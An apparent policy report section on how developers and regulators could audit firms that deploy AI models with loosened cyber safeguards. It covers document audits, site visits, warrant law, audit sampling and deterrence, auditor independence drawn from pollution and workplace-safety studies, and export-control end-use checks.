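Regulators can be very slow. The FTC began its attempt to tighten the Facebook order in 2023 and was still in court three years later, whereas a developer can suspend a suspicious account the same day. Developers should therefore do the routine audits and suspend accounts in emergencies. A regulator should be able to audit the largest customers and the developer's competitors directly, and to inspect the developer's records of whom it audited, what it found and how much each customer paid. If a developer had audited 40 firms that each paid less than $100,000 a year and none that paid more than $10 million, the regulator would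 know to start with the customers that paid the most.

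## What auditors check in documents and on site

Suppose Orrin Vale Testing gives a vague answer about its fourth key, and the developer uses its audit right. The contract requires the firm to keep its usage logs for 14 months and to stop deleting them as soon as it receives notice of an audit. In February an outside auditor asks for documents, and will visit the office if the documents leave questions unanswered.

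### The document audit

The auditor begins by matching the user list to staff records. Orrin Vale reported 40 approved users at the end of December. Seven had joined and five had left during the year, so 45 people had access at some point. The auditor needs payroll entries for all 45 and the dates on which the five leavers lost their access. These records can show that every log-in belonged to a real employee, but not who was typing, so a firm could still let an outsider in by having an approved tester share a password.

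Matching the work to clients' permission is harder, because there are 118 tests and more than a million log entries. Suppose the auditor picks 300 entries at random and asks to see the client's permission for each. If 1% of entries had no permission, the auditor would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. But a break-in might use only 118 of the 1.18 million declared requests, or 0.01%, which would reduce the chance to about 3%.

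It would be better to have software extract every address the firm's tools contacted and compare each one with the ranges clients approved. This would catch the tester who scanned a machine outside the agreed range, even if the firm hadn't reported it. It would miss an attack in which the model only wrote the code and someone ran it from another computer. A dishonest firm could also forge a permission letter, so the auditor should call some clients, using contact details from a public source, and check that they own the systems they approved.

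Comparing declared volume with the developer's bills has already exposed the fourth key. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a similar check for cloud companies, comparing the computing time allocated to each customer with the hours billed. Neither check shows what the customer did. A developer's bills also cover only its own models, and a firm could send its worst requests to a rival developer. The auditor should therefore search the firm's accounts for payments to other AI and cloud companies, although payments an employee made personally would not appear there.

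Finally, auditors compare the developer's alerts with the firm's incident tickets. Orrin Vale attributed 29 of its 31 alerts to authorised tests. The ticket system should show when someone opened each case, who closed it and what evidence they read. If a manager closed 20 cases in ten minutes the day before the report was due, nobody properly investigated them. Auditors can't use the tickets to find misuse that never caused an alert, and a careful violator would write plausible notes as each case arose.

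Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks on chip exports as low in effectiveness, because a company can forge papers and conceal its owners. The rating reflects their judgement rather than a test, and it may be too harsh for AI deployers. A chip exporter supplies most of its own paperwork, but a deployer such as Orrin Vale can't alter the developer's count of its requests.

### The site visit

A site visit lets the auditor check whether the firm works the way its documents suggest. The visit has five parts. The auditor should choose the examples after arriving so that nobody can prepare them.

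Auditors check the live configuration by having an administrator open the console and show them the screens they choose. They can see who has access, which keys exist, whether logging is on and which safeguards are off. This establishes the settings on that day, and the change history may show what they were last month. Neither check covers improper work done in a separate account that the firm never opens in front of the auditors.

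The auditor picks a test and follows it from the client's request through the permission, prompts, tool actions and findings to the invoice. This shows whether the controls work together, but one properly run test is weak evidence about the other 117, and a firm can leave an improper test off the list. The auditor should therefore also work backwards from an odd log entry, such as a request made with the fourth key at three in the morning. The request is probably legitimate if it traces back to a client who agreed to overnight retests, but the developer has a serious problem if it traces back to a server nobody recognises.

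**Interviews.** The auditor interviews testers separately and asks them the same practical questions, such as what they do when a client adds a new address halfway through a test. Different answers suggest that the written rule isn't followed in practice. Managers can coach staff, and staff may fear for their jobs, so interviews are more useful for finding leads than for proving anything. A confidential way to contact the auditor afterwards would help.

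**Undeclared accounts.** Network records, saved passwords and expense claims can reveal accounts that the firm didn't list, but they won't reveal a personal laptop used at home.

**Custody of weights.** Orrin Vale has a public model that it downloaded and a version that it fine-tuned on old test reports. The public model needs little protection, but the fine-tuned one might reproduce details of clients' security flaws. The auditor checks where the copies are, who can move them and whether backups have the same protection. A clean result doesn't prove that nobody took a copy, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

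A firm can also stage an entire inspection. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

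Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone present and confirm that the equipment works. A deployer could similarly mislead an auditor by showing a demonstration account with clean logs. To test for this, the auditor could have a tester send the model a harmless request at an agreed moment while the developer checks which account it comes from.

A live video tour costs less than a visit. The auditor directs the camera and gives staff unexpected instructions, which makes it harder for them to substitute a recorded or AI-generated feed. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such tours as medium and that of physical inspections as high. The gap is probably smaller for a console, which an auditor can read over a shared screen, than for a room that might contain an undeclared computer.

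Auditors can't visit a company they don't know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists moving work to an unregistered organisation as one way to evade inspection. Orrin Vale's founders could do this with a second company. Avellar and Grunewald note that early international nuclear safeguards relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to the failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accordingly lists auditors and record-keeping for declared organisations, but whistleblowers and intelligence gathering for covert projects.

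### Comparing the methods

The costs below are rough guesses for a firm of Orrin Vale's size and cover the work of both the firm and the auditor.

| | Annual report | Document audit | Site visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gained | The firm's own account of its clients, purposes and incidents | Whether that account agrees with staff, client and developer records | Whether daily practice agrees with the records |
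| Likely to catch | Careless errors | Missing permissions, alerts nobody investigated | Hidden accounts, controls that exist only on paper |
| Likely to miss | Anything the firm leaves out | Good forgeries, unrecorded work | Work done elsewhere |
| Cost | One week of one person's time | Three to six weeks | Another two to four weeks, plus travel |
| Intrusion | Low | Medium: an outsider reads client and staff records | High: an outsider sees live systems and questions staff |

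The document audit seems the best value for most firms. It checks the report against evidence from other people, and much of the matching can be automated. A visit makes more sense when the documents conflict, or when a firm's access is so dangerous that even a small chance of concealment matters.

### Levels of access and assurance

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that restricted access can limit an audit to what a company's policies intend, without testing whether its controls work. For example, an auditor can confirm that Orrin Vale has a rule on client permission by reading it, but would need the logs to find out whether testers follow it.

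*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of leading developers. The right-hand column below adapts them to deployers.

| Level | Audit of a developer | Closest equivalent for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks. The auditor tests one system through its interface and largely trusts what the company says | A review of the annual report, policies and a few records |
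| AAL-2, moderate | Months. The auditor sees internal documents and samples of logs, and interviews staff in several departments | The document audit and site visit described above |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. The auditor can examine any system or decision and monitors continuously | Constant access to the deployer's live logs and settings |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections and check the hardware for tampering | Probably excessive for any private testing firm |

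Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

A firm of 62 people could hardly pay those prices, but it shouldn't have to. An audit of a developer includes expensive tests of what the model can do, and at higher levels the auditor also examines the model's training and internal workings. Orrin Vale didn't build the developer's model, so Orrin Vale's auditor can skip most of this and concentrate on who used the model, for what and with whose permission. The fine-tuned model is an exception, because only Orrin Vale can explain the changes it made.

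Other parts of the scheme apply well to deployers. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence and confirm that the system they examined is the one in use. The harmless test request provides a similar check for a deployer. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A clean audit of Orrin Vale should lapse if the firm gets a much more capable model or starts selling access to clients.

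The main difficulty is that an AAL-2 audit assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. That assumption is reasonable for most deployers, but not for the few that would do the most harm. The developer's traffic records partly solve this problem, because they give the auditor evidence that the deployer doesn't control. An auditor of a developer often has no comparable outside source.

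### Deleted logs, privileged work, foreign deployers and scattered agents

Orrin Vale switched off its logging for nine days in August. At its average rate for the year, about 29,000 requests on the three declared keys would be missing from its logs. The developer deleted its copies of the request text long ago but still has the daily totals. The auditor can compare those totals with normal days, find out who changed the setting and ask clients for their own records of tests during the gap. If traffic was normal and the server move is well documented, the auditor can reasonably accept the explanation but still won't know what the requests contained. Deleting logs after the audit notice is more serious, and the contract should treat it as a breach. Otherwise firms will find it safer to destroy damaging evidence than to produce it.

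Legal privilege protects some communications between lawyers and clients, and may cover a security test that a law firm orders after a break-in. The privilege generally belongs to the client, so Orrin Vale can't give it up to satisfy an auditor. It could instead list each privileged job's date, law firm, approved addresses and number of requests. If an entry looks wrong, an independent lawyer could read the underlying material and report only whether the work had permission. Some firms might use the label to hide improper work, so a jump in the share of jobs labeled privileged from 5% to 40% would deserve an explanation.

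A foreign deployer can agree to an audit by contract, and the developer can suspend a deployer that refuses. Auditing a foreign deployer is harder for a government. Avellar and Grunewald note that tracing chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because officials would need the company's records and possibly access to its premises. Officials would face the same problem with usage logs. If local law prevents the logs from leaving the country, a local auditor could read them there and send back only the findings.

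An agent that uses several companies' services can leave each company with only part of the record. Suppose it plans a test with one company's model, writes code with another's and runs it on a rented server. The auditor should start with the server, because its outgoing traffic can show which systems it contacted and which models it called. A job number attached to every request would let the auditor join the logs, though a violator could omit it. Avellar and Grunewald see a similar problem with customers who split computing work among cloud companies, and suggest an information-sharing platform like those banks use against fraud. This could work for suspicious accounts, but sharing every request would expose too much about innocent clients.

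### When US officials need a warrant

A developer can rely on the consent its customer gave in the contract, but a US government inspector must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace inspections, the Supreme Court held that the general warrant requirement applies to businesses as well as homes. Inspectors don't need a warrant if the owner consents, and the Court expected most owners to consent.

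Usage logs are more like the hotel registers in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles made hotels keep guests' details for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. Police could immediately arrest a hotel owner who refused. The court struck down the inspection power by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before facing a penalty. It left the record-keeping duty in place.

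This requirement is fairly easy to meet. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without probable cause to believe that the business broke a rule. The business can hand over the records or object. If officers reasonably suspect that the business will alter the records before the hearing, they can guard the records until then. Officers can also obtain a warrant for a surprise inspection without telling the business.

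An administrator could delete a log on a rented server from home, so the log is harder to guard than a hotel register. A law on AI deployers should therefore require a firm to preserve its logs once it receives a subpoena, and let the agency order the server's host to keep a copy.

Officials could also ask the developer or host for the records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* treats the protection of chat histories held by AI companies as an emerging legal issue. This may not work if the customer holds both the records and the encryption keys, as in Anthropic's new system. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, warns of significant constitutional problems if the government compels access to encrypted user data or makes companies build a way to decrypt it.

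The EU's market surveillance authorities have a broader power to enter business premises and inspect without notice.

### Whether AI deployment is a closely regulated industry

US inspectors can sometimes avoid the need for a warrant or prior review if a business belongs to a "closely regulated" industry. By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Even in those industries, the inspections must meet three conditions, which *Patel* takes from *New York v. Burger* (1987), the junkyard case:

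1. The government has a substantial interest in the regulation.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The rules make inspections certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

The best argument for including AI deployers is that their models can be dangerous. The court excluded hotels partly because running one doesn't inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public. A firm with a model that writes working attack tools is more like a gun dealer than a hotel. The regulation also doesn't have to be old. In *Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a fairly recent set of rules because car junkyards were a new branch of a trade that New York had long regulated.

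Lower courts have also been more willing to uphold inspections. New York's highest court, for example, upheld inspections of truck drivers' electronic logs (Insurance Journal, 2023). The logging devices record only at set times, such as when the vehicle is turned on and once an hour while driving, and officers can retrieve the data without entering the cab. An AI usage log can contain a client's code and its weaknesses, so the ruling gives only limited support for letting inspectors read full prompts. It would better support a rule that let them see times, accounts and the addresses tested.

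A current dispute over New York City's trip records could matter even more. The city requires for-hire car companies to submit a monthly record of every trip, with locations to within three feet, and keeps the records indefinitely. The chauffeur company Wheely sued, but a federal judge upheld the rules on 10 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). She found the industry pervasively regulated and held that companies could in any case seek review in state court before paying a penalty.

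The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Wheely's appeal, argues that having many rules can't be enough, because almost any modern industry would then qualify. It adds that prior review is meaningless when a regulation demands all the records all the time. The Chamber represents businesses that would rather not hand over their data, but its second point is strong, because a judge can narrow a subpoena for one week of Orrin Vale's logs but has no specific request to narrow when a standing order covers every log.

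Giannotti (2026) reports in *Privacy ‘an asymmetrical risk’ for the rich* that the appeal was still pending in August. To show what can happen to such data, she describes how the city released 173 million poorly anonymised taxi records in 2014, and an analyst used them to identify one of the actor Bradley Cooper's rides. A leak of security firms' logs could show criminals how to break into their clients.

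A 2024 federal appeals case about a Kansas animal-licensing law suggests how a court might approach inspections of AI deployers. The Animal Legal & Historical Center lists the factors the court considered relevant, including the history of warrantless inspections, the extent of the regulation and whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes. For AI deployers, all three weigh against warrantless inspections. Nobody in the United States has routinely inspected them, and they need no federal AI licence. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out that the June 2026 executive order expressly avoided creating one.

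State AI safety laws don't fill the gap. California's law relies on developers to disclose how they manage risks and lets government bodies check their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Illinois's bill adds yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Akerman, but those audits are also of developers. A testing firm that buys access to a model could therefore reasonably say it had no warning that officials might inspect the firm without a warrant.

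AI deployment as a whole is therefore very unlikely to qualify as a closely regulated industry. It includes banks, hospitals and shops with a customer-service chatbot, and treating them all as closely regulated would turn a narrow exception into the general rule, which the court refused to do in *Patel*. Firms that use models with loosened cyber safeguards might qualify one day if Congress licensed them and set a fixed inspection schedule. Until then, an agency would do better to rely on subpoenas, duties to preserve logs and occasional surprise warrants. These would give it most of the same evidence with much less risk that a court would strike down the programme.

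## How many audits are needed and who should choose the auditor

A developer or regulator with a clear right to audit has to decide how many deployers to audit each year. Auditing all of them would catch the most misuse, but each document audit takes three to six weeks of work. The usual alternative is to audit a random sample.

### The chance of finding a violator

Suppose there are N deployers, v of them are breaking the rules, and the developer audits n of them at random. The chance that it audits at least one violator is

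1 − C(N−v, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no violator.

Suppose three of 150 deployers are violators and 15 deployers are audited at random. The chance that the first violator is among the 135 not audited is 135/150. If it is, the chance for the second is 134/149, and if both are, the chance for the third is 133/148. Multiplying these gives a 73% chance that no violator is audited, and so a 27% chance that at least one is.

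| Audits (of 150) | At least one of three violators audited | At least one recognised, if an audit recognises half of violations | All three audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27% | 14% | Under 0.1% |
| 50 | 71% | 42% | 4% |
| 95 | 95% | 68% | 25% |
| 150 | 100% | 88% | 100% |

To have a 95% chance of auditing at least one violator, the developer must audit almost two thirds of its deployers. The third column is more realistic because it accounts for violations that auditors miss. Better audits can help more than extra ones. Fifty audits that recognise every violation are slightly more likely to find a violator than 95 that recognise half.

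The work is manageable for 150 deployers. Auditing 10% of them would mean 15 audits and take 45 to 90 weeks of auditors' and firms' time combined, or a year's work for one or two people. At the same rate, 100,000 deployers would need 10,000 audits and the full-time work of roughly 650 to 1,300 people. At the 63% rate, they would need about 63,000 audits and 4,100 to 8,300 people.

A regulator may not need the same audit rate, depending on what it wants to learn. If 2% of the 100,000 deployers were violators, as in the smaller group, 149 random audits would give a 95% chance of including at least one. The regulator could find out with few audits whether misuse was common, but it would miss nearly all of the 2,000 violators. If only three of the 100,000 were violators, it would need about 63,000 audits for the same 95% chance. Serious misuse of dual-use models is probably rare, so random audits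 would be a poor way to find it, though they work well for measuring common problems.

### When the risk of an audit deters misuse

Audits can also prevent violations by firms that the auditor never visits. A deployer that calculates its interests will comply when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule for companies that handle personal data. If a developer audits 10% of deployers and recognises half of violations, the chance of detection is 5% a year, so the penalty must be at least 20 times the gain. A firm that could make $100,000 by selling unapproved access would have to face a penalty of more than $2 million. If the developer or a court takes back the $100,000, a further penalty of 19 times that amount is enough.

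Losing access to the model can itself be a large penalty. If a testing firm earns $3 million a year from work that depends on the model, a one-year ban would deter violations worth up to $150,000. Other ways of detecting misuse reduce the penalty needed. If the developer's automated alerts independently caught 15% of violations, the combined chance of detection would rise to 19%, and a penalty of just over five times the gain would be enough.

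Repeated audits also make faults more likely to be found. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 controls and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits. The book concludes that the detection rate matters more than the frequency of audits, but its example gives this limited support. Perfect recognition would raise the three-year figure to 78%, and a fourth audit would have about the same effect. A better reason to improve recognition is that software can do much of the checking at little extra cost.

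The calculation also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching a violation. But a forged permission letter that fooled an auditor last year will probably fool the same auditor again, which is a reason to change auditors every few years.

The threat of a penalty does little to stop several kinds of violator:

- Careless firms, and firms that don't know they are breaking a rule, because they aren't weighing gains against penalties.
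- Employees who misuse a firm's access for their own purposes, and thieves using a stolen key, because the firm pays the penalty.
- Shell companies and firms close to bankruptcy, which can't pay 20 times the gain and may not exist by the time of the audit.
- Spies, terrorists and some criminals, whose gain may be too large, or not financial at all.
- Skilled deceivers, who may reasonably expect an auditor to recognise far fewer than half of their violations.

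The last two groups probably include the people who could do the most damage with a dual-use model. For them, fast suspension and checks before access matter more than a yearly audit. Audits are better suited to ordinary companies tempted to save money by skipping client permissions or sharing log-ins.

### Why a predictable schedule fails

The deterrence condition assumes a fixed chance of an audit, but auditors and deployers react to each other, so neither auditing nobody nor auditing everybody is a stable plan. If the developer audits nobody, more deployers will break the rules. If it audits everybody, calculating deployers will comply, and the developer will start to see the audits as a waste of money and cut them.

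Game theorists call this an inspection game. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains it with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In the stable outcome, inspectors check passengers at random, at a rate equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, they would check one passenger in 20, and a passenger would pay the same on average with or without a ticket. Some people would still travel without one. The city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them.

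When everyone knows the monitoring schedule, pollution can fall on the days it is measured. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many monitoring sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, on dates it published a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor closed.

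A deployer that knew its audit came every March could similarly tidy its accounts in February and postpone any improper work until April. Keeping logs for a long time makes this harder, since the auditor can read April's entries the following year, but it doesn't help with work the firm never logged. The developer should therefore choose both the firms to audit and the audit dates at random.

A developer should announce its audit rate. In the simplest inspection game, a larger fine doesn't reduce violations, because inspectors respond by checking less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties" and notes that people in laboratory experiments do inspect less when punishments are higher, but that offenders respond to the punishments more than the theory predicts. Larger penalties are therefore probably worth having, but a developer might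 use them as an excuse to stop auditing. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the advantage an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. A developer could promise to audit 10% of its verified customers each year and have an outsider draw the names. Customers would know their odds of being audited, and anyone could check later whether the developer had kept its promise.

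### Combining risk scores with random selection

Choosing firms entirely at random wastes audits on those with little opportunity to do harm. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable. That suggests auditing AI deployers more often if they have the fewest safeguards, the most clients or unexplained traffic.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses several criteria to choose workplaces for its main programme of planned inspections outside construction. It selects workplaces with high or rising injury rates, and can also select those with rates far below their industry's average and those that filed no injury report. AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that OSHA inspects the low-rate workplaces "to verify data accuracy and quality control". OSHA's inspection list includes a random sample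 of the workplaces that didn't report, according to Fisher Phillips' *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect* (2025).

A developer could compare each testing firm's incident reports with those of similar firms. A firm that reports no incidents in a year when similar firms report five each may be unusually careful, or it may not be checking for them.

Risk-based selection weakens deterrence among firms with low risk scores. Suppose the developer chooses ten of its 15 audits by risk and draws the other five at random from the remaining 140 deployers. Each of those 140 has a 3.6% chance of an audit. If auditors recognise half of violations, the penalty needed to deter these firms rises from 20 to 56 times the gain from a violation. If no audits were random, a firm that learned how to get a low risk score could ignore audits completely.

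The random share also shows whether the risk score works. If the developer audits only firms it suspects, it never learns how many violations it is missing elsewhere. OSHA once allocated some inspections by lottery, and *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used those inspections to estimate what other selection methods would have achieved. It found that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. A random share of about a third seems reasonable for a new programme, since nobody yet has the data to build a good risk score for AI deployers. The developer could reduce the share later if random audits rarely found violations.

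### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Even a well-chosen sample does little good if the auditors don't report what they find. The Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

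They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often too little to cover the required measurements.
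3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, they reported only 7% of plants as over the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

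Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply a result of hiring better auditors. The plants also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research centre that the four economists are affiliated with, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

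Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they can't say which mattered most. Their non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had some additional effect in the second year. The new system didn't end false reporting, and roughly 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in the first year.

The lesson about auditors' incentives probably applies well to AI. An auditor whom Orrin Vale Testing chose and paid would have the same reason to overlook the fourth key as a Gujarat auditor had to overlook a dirty chimney. Repeat checks could even be easier than in Gujarat. Pollution changes from day to day, but a preserved log doesn't, so two auditors who read the same 300 entries should reach nearly the same findings.

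The lesson about deployers' behaviour is less certain. A second pollution reading checks the plant's emissions as well as the auditor's work, whereas rereading a log that the deployer forged checks only the auditor's work. Gujarat's regulator also punished plants often, so more truthful audits gave them a strong reason to clean up. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the study that later filed audit reports. Truthful audits would have less effect on AI deployers if developers rarely suspended them. Repeating an AI audit also exposes clients' secrets to another outsider.

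### When independent monitors win other contracts

China tried a similar reform in 2016, when the central government took air quality monitoring stations away from city governments and gave them to six companies that it chose and paid. City leaders' careers depended partly on the readings, and officials had tampered with stations, for example by spraying water near the sensors.

In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found that cities responded by giving their monitoring company other government contracts. The probability that a city had awarded such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After these deals, the stations reported less pollution, but satellites showed no change. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that in cities with such contracts, collusion undid 65% to 130% of the improvement from the reform.

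A deployer could influence its auditor by buying other services from it. This is a serious risk for AI audits, because the people qualified to audit a security firm often sell security services themselves. A deployer could hire its auditor to train its staff or test a client's network, and neither side would need to mention the audit. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, since the deployer can wait until it knows who its auditor is. Auditors should therefore be barred from selling anything else to a deployer during the audit and for some time afterwards, perhaps two years.

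### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected firms in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator hadn't chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval of about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no evidence that inspections harmed jobs, sales or firms' survival.

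The study's design was weaker than a full randomized trial because the researchers didn't have the full list from which the regulator drew its sample. Instead, they compared each inspected firm with one of similar size in the same industry and region. The US Department of Labor's review of the study therefore rates its evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

The same researchers later studied 13,251 workplaces in OSHA's federal inspection lottery. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries in the years after selection, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. That figure understates the effect of an actual inspection, because OSHA didn't inspect every workplace it chose and later inspected some it hadn't chosen. Johnson and colleagues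 estimate that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. Together, the studies suggest that inspections modestly reduce injuries.

These results are most relevant to careless deployers. Few employers want their workers to get hurt, so an inspector who points out a missing guard on a machine may tell the owner something useful. An auditor can help a well-meaning AI firm in the same way by finding that a departed tester still has a log-in. But someone who hides an attack behind a forged permission letter already knows about the problem. The California study also doesn't test the deterrence condition, because it couldn't measure whether the threat of inspection made other firms safer, as Levine (2012) acknowledged in testimony to Congress under the same title.

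Levine and his colleagues counted injuries from insurance claims instead of firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make it look as if inspections cause injuries. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturers reported more than doubled. Deployers might likewise report more incidents after a developer starts auditing them, and the developer shouldn't take the increase as a sign of more misuse. The developer's own alerts would be a better measure, although they miss some misuse too.

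### Who should choose, pay and re-check the auditors

Deployers shouldn't choose their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies do this has caused recurring problems in other industries. They add that paying auditors the same fee whatever they find isn't enough protection, because an auditor may still hope for more work from a satisfied client.

Letting the developer choose is better, but an auditor who depends on the developer for work can probably guess which customers it wants to keep and which competitors it wants found at fault. A regulator should therefore keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them at random, after excluding those with ties to the deployer or the developer. If no regulator has this job, several developers could set up an independent body to do it.

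In India, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any choice. National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, and they exclude auditors who have other contracts with the company. The rules leave the method of payment to later guidelines, so they don't yet guarantee that auditors will be paid from a central fund, as they were in the Gujarat experiment.

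Deployers of AI models with loosened safeguards should pay a fixed fee into a central fund, whether or not they are randomly selected for an audit that year. The fee could rise with the number of approved users, so that a firm of ten doesn't pay as much as a bank. The fund should pay auditors enough to do the work properly, because an auditor who is paid for only three days of a three-week audit will probably spend three days on it.

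No auditor should depend heavily on one deployer. Brundage and colleagues cite other fields that limit the share of an auditor's yearly fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. They worry that these limits may be too strict for auditors of frontier developers, because there are so few of those companies. Auditors of deployers should find the limits easier to meet, because there are far more deployers.

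The same central body should arrange the repeat checks, using people who never do first audits of these deployers, a role engineering colleges filled in Gujarat. Repeating 20% of audits is a sensible starting point, but with 15 audits a year that is only three checks. In a new programme, the body should probably repeat a third or more until it knows which auditors are reliable. It should reward auditors when their findings match the repeat check, not for each violation they find, which would encourage them to invent some.

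The developer can also test an auditor with a problem it already knows about. For example, it could keep quiet about Orrin Vale's fourth key and see whether the auditor reports it. The developer would notice if the auditor missed the key, whereas a repeat check might not reveal the error if both auditors made the same mistake. The developer should use this test only when it is safe to delay acting on the problem.

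## Export control: checking how buyers use dual-use goods

Export authorities license goods with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips, aircraft parts and laboratory equipment. They can't watch these goods once they leave the country, so for decades they have sent inspectors to customers abroad. Their work covers every step a model developer would need, from the customer's first promise to the penalty for breaking it.

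### From the buyer's promise to the visit

Suppose an American company sells a precision machine tool to a foreign factory that makes aircraft parts. If the sale needs a licence, the process has roughly six steps.

1. The buyer states in writing what it will use the machine for. Britain's version for military goods, the Export Control Joint Unit's *Military goods, software and technology undertaking template*, also makes the buyer confirm that it won't pass the goods on outside the licence terms or use them for weapons of mass destruction.
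2. The government issues a licence, often with conditions.
3. The seller keeps the licence, the invoice and the shipping papers.
4. An analyst at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky sales.
5. An export control officer, usually one posted at an American embassy or consulate, visits the factory to confirm that the machine is there and does the work the buyer declared.
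6. The officer recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

BIS can also visit before it grants the licence, to check that the buyer is genuine.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus, explains the ratings. A buyer that follows the licence gets a favourable rating. Signs of misuse or resale lead to an unfavourable rating, after which the analyst should put the buyer on an internal watch list and open a lead for investigators. A check is "unverified" if the officer can't complete it, for example because the buyer refuses to cooperate, closes off part of the site or can't be found.

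BIS puts unverified buyers on the watch list too, and it can add them to the public Unverified List. The list names foreign companies and people whose legitimacy officials couldn't confirm through a check, and being listed leads to tighter restrictions and closer scrutiny of their shipments. A company can be on the list without having broken any rule. An "unverified" rating could also be useful to model developers. Orrin Vale Testing's failure to explain its fourth key wouldn't prove misuse, but the developer shouldn't record the audit as a pass.

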